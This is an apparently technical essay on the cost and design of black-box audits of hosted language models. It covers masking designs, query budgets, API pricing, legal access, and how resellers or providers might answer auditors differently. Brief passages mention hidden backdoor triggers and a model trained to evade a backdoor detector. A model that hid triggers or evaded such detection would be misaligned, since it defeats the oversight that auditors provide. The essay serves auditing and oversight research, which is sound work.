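OpenAI charges half price for batch processing with a 24-hour window. Since November 17, it has also offered 30% off with a two-hour window and 40% off with an eight-hour window on some models, including GPT-6 Luna and the newer GPT-6.2 models.

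If a batch is not finished after 24 hours, OpenAI cancels the remaining requests and charges for the completed ones. With random masks, losing 5% of the replies only makes the sample slightly smaller. SPEX is more fragile because each bin total is a signed average of every reply in its batch. One missing reply therefore affects all 256 bins, and the auditor has to resend the missing masks before decoding.

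Caching, which makes repeated text cheaper, doesn't help when each mask is sent only once, because two random masks usually differ within the first few passages. Writing to the cache costs 25% more than ordinary input, so the auditor should turn off automatic cache writes.

The lowest paid tier for GPT-6 Astra allows 5,000 requests and a million tokens per minute. An audit with 2,000-token prompts reaches the token limit first, at 500 calls per minute. Higher tiers allow more, but OpenAI advises customers who already send a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by at most 50% every 15 minutes. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes a similar system with separate limits for input and output tokens.

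### One prompt with 100 passages

Suppose each of the 100 passages has 20 tokens, so the full prompt has 2,000. The auditor uses GPT-6 Sol with reasoning off and asks for a one-token answer. Each call takes two seconds, and the rate limit is a million tokens per minute. The table uses 2,000 tokens for every mask, which is right if placeholders replace the hidden text. Deleting the hidden text instead would roughly halve the token count for random masks.

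| Design | Queries | Input tokens | Cost | Time, live | Time, one batch a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEX, b = 8 | 31,488 | 63 million | $126 | 63 minutes | 1 day |
| ProxySPEX, 4n log₂ n masks | 2,658 | 5.3 million | $11 | 5 minutes | 1 day |
| Partly adaptive, grid pools | at most 812 | 1.6 million | $3 | 2 minutes | 44 days |
| Fully adaptive | at most 412 | 0.8 million | $2 | 14 minutes | 411 days |

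The fully adaptive search makes several hundred calls in sequence, which is practical when the API answers live but would take several hundred days at one batch a day. OpenAI might retire the model before the search finished, since it promises only six months' notice for generally available models. The partly adaptive algorithm, at the general estimate of 60 rounds, would take two months with daily batches, or five days with two-hour windows where a model supports them. Neither discount is worth the wait here, because halving a $3 bill saves only $1.50.

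The one-day estimate for SPEX assumes that the batch queue can hold all 63 million tokens at once. On the lowest tier for GPT-6 Astra, the queue holds 3 million tokens, so the audit would take 21 successive batches. The next tier's queue holds 200 million, which is enough for all of them at once.

The adaptive designs have the lowest estimated costs, but those estimates assume exact replies. With the moderate noise in the earlier example, the fully adaptive limit rises to about 3,300 queries, more than ProxySPEX uses. For a hosted model, the risk of mistakenly dropping a whole bin is hard to justify for a saving of $9.

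SPEX also needs its full budget. Butler and colleagues tested how well each method picks the features whose removal changes the output most, using 8n log₂ n masks. ProxySPEX outperformed single-feature LASSO on all four tasks, but SPEX outperformed it only on sentiment analysis because it had too few masks on the other three.

A complete audit includes the checks as well as the search:

| Step | Queries |
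|---|---|
| ProxySPEX search | 2,658 |
| Fresh masks for R² | 1,000 |
| Direct confirmation of 20 triples, other passages hidden | 141 |
| The same, other passages shown | 140 |
| Hiding each passage separately | 101 |
| Direct confirmation with a second masking rule | 141 |
| Total | 4,181 |

This costs about $17 on GPT-6 Sol. Repeating the search with new masks, to see how stable the list is, brings the total to 6,839 queries and $27. The checks are cheap enough that an audit should generally include them.

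### Models that return only text

GPT-6 Astra returns text, so the auditor can record only whether each reply agrees with the original answer. Newer OpenAI models also reject requests for several answers to one prompt, so every sample is a separate call. Sampling many masks once each is then better than sampling a few masks repeatedly.

A yes-or-no reply has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. By the earlier calculation for random masks, the largest chance error among the 166,751 estimated parity coefficients is about 0.034 with 5,315 masks. A triple that changes the probability of the answer by some amount has parity coefficients one eighth that size, so it stands out from chance error only if the change is at least 0.27. Detecting changes of 0.1 takes about 38,000 masks.

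If each reply uses 200 output tokens, including some reasoning, a call costs about three cents. The smaller audit then costs $159 and the larger one $1,150, and batch prices halve both. Both audits cost far more than they would with log-probabilities, and they detect only strong effects.

### Auditing many inputs

An audit of 200 inputs with 4n log₂ n masks each takes about 530,000 calls and just over a billion tokens. That costs about $2,100 on GPT-6 Sol, or half as much in batches, and takes 18 hours at a million tokens per minute. GPT-6 Luna would cost $106, less than the $500 in monthly API credits that OpenAI offers some ChatGPT subscribers. Text-only replies from GPT-6 Astra would cost around $16,000 and still reveal only very strong interactions in each input.

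The number of rounds does not grow with the number of inputs, because an auditor can run 200 partly adaptive searches side by side and put the next masks for all of them into the same batch. This takes at most 162,400 calls, still in 44 rounds. The batch discount now saves about $325, which may matter to a small organisation that can wait six weeks.

There are also ways to use fewer calls:

- Coarser features. Merging the 100 passages into 20 groups of five reduces the search to 346 masks. If only six passages matter, they lie in at most six groups, and a second search among those 30 passages takes 589 masks. The total of 935 is about a third of the original 2,658. But if 45 scattered passages matter, about 19 of the 20 groups contain at least one of them, and the first search has achieved almost nothing.
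- Screening the inputs. The auditor can send 300 random masks for every input and fit a surrogate without interactions. If it predicts held-out masks and the full input well, the search for that input can stop there. If a quarter of the 200 inputs need the full search, and the auditor reuses the first 300 replies, the total is about 178,000 calls.
- Reusing earlier findings. If all inputs follow one template, such as a form with the same fields, the sets found in the first few are good candidates for the rest. Confirming 20 known triples takes 141 queries per input, or 28,200 for 200 inputs.

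Reuse is the riskiest of these, given how much the interactions changed when Qin and colleagues made trivial edits to a prompt's template. Confirming old candidates also cannot find new interactions, so the auditor still needs fresh masks on every input to measure how much the old list explains.

It may be better to audit fewer prompts. If an audit of 59 random prompts finds no harmful interactions, the limit on the share of affected prompts is 5%, as calculated earlier. Auditing 200 lowers that limit only to 1.5%. Auditing 59 prompts takes about 157,000 calls and costs $627 on GPT-6 Sol.

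### Choosing a design

The table gives a suitable design for one input with 100 passages and interactions among up to three passages. The query counts cover only the search.

| Reply | Noise | Rounds | Queries | Design | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Low | One | About 100 | Hide each passage separately | Effect of removing each passage from the full input; nothing about interactions |
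| Log-probability | Low or moderate | One | 1,300–5,300 | Random masks and boosted trees (ProxySPEX) | Main interactions, with a measured R²; the list may be incomplete |
| Log-probability | Low or moderate | One | About 31,000 | SPEX | The same, with a better chance of finding pure parities |
| Log-probability, open model on fixed hardware | Negligible | Up to 44 (partly adaptive) or 411 (fully adaptive), live | 400–800 | Partly or fully adaptive search | All coefficients above a threshold, if they are few and do not cancel |
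| Sampled text | High | One | 5,000–38,000 | Random masks, one sample each | Only interactions that change the probability by about 0.1–0.3 or more |
| Stable label that fits a hypergraph | None | About 20 | About 20 | Binary search for one edge | One combination that is enough to trigger the label; others may exist |

In most audits of a hosted model, the second row is the sensible default. The auditor can send all the random masks in one batch, missing replies do little harm, and the same data can later be used to fit other surrogates. SPEX makes sense when the auditor has a specific reason to expect interactions that single-feature effects don't reveal.

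None of these designs supports a claim that a model never does something. An auditor who needs to support such a claim has to test every case or look inside the model.

### Terms of use and legal access

Commercial terms can restrict systematic querying. OpenAI and Anthropic have forbidden customers to reverse-engineer their services or use outputs to build competing models. A surrogate for one prompt is useless as a competing product, but thousands of near-identical queries can look like an attempt to copy the model. Providers have some reason to worry about copying. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, cite a proof that an outsider can learn certain simple language models efficiently from conditional queries. An auditor should ask for written permission before starting, because the provider may otherwise suspend the account halfway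 through.

European law gives the strongest right of access, but only to the regulator. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and a provider that refuses may be fined. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, but auditors it has not appointed cannot invoke the article. These powers took effect in August 2026, and the Act leaves details such as how experts are selected to implementing rules.

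Under the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, providers of the most capable models should give enough independent evaluators free access and should not retaliate against good-faith testing. This reduces evaluators' costs and legal risk, but an evaluator who needs log-probabilities for supplied text would still have to negotiate for them.

Other laws cover narrower cases. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, but that is not a right to send masked queries to a model. Ajarra and Basu also point to New York City's requirement for bias audits of automated decision systems, and to Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. A lender that has to explain a refusal could use masking to prepare its answer, but the right to the explanation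 belongs to the applicant.

### Providers that answer auditors differently

All these calculations assume the auditor is querying the same model as everyone else. Resellers in particular have a motive to cheat, because they can charge for an expensive model and pass the query to a cheap one. To test for this, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask the official model for obscure numerical facts and keep the questions it answers the same way every time, right or wrong. They then ask the reseller these questions and check whether its answers differ from the official model's more often than the official model's answers differ from one another.

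In tests on 16 commercial models, the method detected all 155 substitutions by a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms on the 16 genuine models. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints across six platforms. Checking GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the questions are ready, so the check is worth running before any audit through a reseller.

A reseller could also send only some of the requests to another model. In simulations, a version of the test detected this 95% of the time when 15% of requests were diverted. At that rate, about 62 replies in a 412-query adaptive search would come from the wrong model, and any of them could make the auditor drop a bin.

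The test needs an honest official API for comparison, so it can't show that the official provider treats auditors differently. Fang and colleagues also warn that a reseller who recognises test questions can forward just those to the genuine model. Masked queries are easy to recognise because they are hundreds of copies of one text with different gaps. An auditor can send some of the same masks from an ordinary customer's account, spread over time and mixed with other traffic, and compare the replies. This makes selective treatment harder but doesn't rule it out.

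Ajarra and Basu worked out how many queries an audit needs when the model's owner alters some replies. They study fairness audits that look for the largest gap in average output between any two protected groups. In their setup, the owner watches the auditor's current estimate and starts changing replies to hide the gap.

With honest replies, the number of queries is at most on the order of

(D + ln(4/δ)) / ε

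where ε is the allowed error, δ is the chance of failure, and D measures how varied the possible patterns of disparity are. For D = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to about 290 queries. Their lower bound for the same case is only about 10. Both figures leave out constants, so the true number could be far from either.

If the owner alters each reply with a probability below one half, regardless of what came before, a more robust version of their method needs the same order of queries, plus terms that depend on how often the owner cheats. The limit is one half because a yes-or-no answer that is wrong half the time carries no information. But an owner who recognises every audit query can alter every reply, and then no number of queries is enough. The theorem also covers gaps between groups of inputs, but there is no comparable result yet for interactions within a prompt.

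### Gains from gradient access

An auditor who can compute gradients learns from one call how the output responds to a small change in every feature. Suppose the auditor of the four-feature example can show a feature partly, with xᵢ anywhere between 0 and 1. The gradient of f(x) = 2x₁ + 5x₂x₃ − 3x₁x₄ is

(2 − 3x₄, 5x₃, 5x₂, −3x₁)

On the full input, the gradient is (−1, 5, 5, −3), the same four scores the auditor got from five queries by hiding the features one at a time. Differentiating again with respect to x₁ gives (0, 0, 0, −3), which shows that feature 1 interacts only with feature 4. With 100 passages, repeating this second step once for each passage would cover all 4,950 pairs.

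A language model is not this simple. Its output can curve as a single passage fades out, so the effect of fading it slightly may differ a lot from the effect of removing it. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, found a way to correct for the curvature. Their method, published in November 2026, estimates the effect of removing each of n parts of a prompt:

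1. Write the output as a Taylor series around the full prompt, with one variable for how far each part has faded. One gradient gives the first-order terms for all n parts.
2. Estimate the higher-order terms by measuring how the gradient changes along random directions. Each direction provides information about every part.
3. Find the parts whose estimates look least reliable, and remove those directly.

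The number of calls is on the order of √(ln(1/ε))/ε, where ε is the allowed error, and does not depend on n, the number of parts. Provably, no method with this kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor, except when removing all n parts one by one takes fewer calls.

With the constant set to 1, an error of 0.1 takes about 15 calls and an error of 0.01 takes about 215. For 100 passages, the gain is modest, and at an error of 0.01 it is better to remove each passage in turn, which takes about 100 calls. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens with each token as a feature, the same error takes about 215 calls instead of 10,000, but each call takes more computation than an ordinary query.

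The guarantee holds only if the model is stable, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink quickly and their total size does not grow with prompt length. Liaw and colleagues found that the terms decayed consistently with this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and tested the method there on a retrieval task. They fade part of the prompt by reducing the attention it receives, and note that other ways of fading may not be stable. It is not known whether much larger models behave the same way.

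The method also finds only the effects of single removals. It would give both of two duplicate passages a score near zero, as hiding them one at a time does. Liaw and colleagues build on an earlier technique by Gunn that estimates the effects of k arbitrary removals of training data. The number of training runs it needs grows only with log k. If this also held for prompts, the technique could cover all 166,750 sets of up to three passages. Each triple's interaction would then combine eight estimates, so its error could be up to eight times that of a single estimate.

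### Whether black-box access is enough

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from queries alone. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that access to a model's internals allows stronger attacks, better explanations and fine-tuning that brings out hidden abilities. They also want auditors to see documents about how the developer built and tested the model. Khilar's work on backdoors supports their case, since it used model weights to recover parts of hidden triggers that no realistic number of queries would have revealed.

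There is also a reasonable case for auditing through queries alone. Queries test the product that customers use, including filters and hidden instructions that are not in the weights. Other people can repeat the audit without special permission, and the developer does not risk a leak. Some questions also need less information than a full copy of the model would provide. In experiments by Ajarra and Basu, auditors estimated fairness gaps accurately even though several different models still fitted all the replies.

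Much of the disagreement arises because auditors want to make different claims. If replacing four words in a prompt changes a wrong answer, that is good evidence that those words caused it, and a gradient would add little. Ordinary queries are inadequate for showing that a model has no hidden trigger. Access to the weights doesn't guarantee success either, because an attacker defeated Khilar's method by training the model to evade it.

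The most useful change for finding interactions would be for providers to return log-probabilities for answers the auditor supplies, and to keep one version of the model fixed during the audit. Auditors could then score the original free-text answer instead of using sampling or multiple choice. This would require much less access than releasing the weights. Providers might worry that it makes the model easier to copy, but they could limit it to approved auditors and a fixed number of queries. A ProxySPEX audit with all its checks would need fewer than 5,000 queries per prompt.
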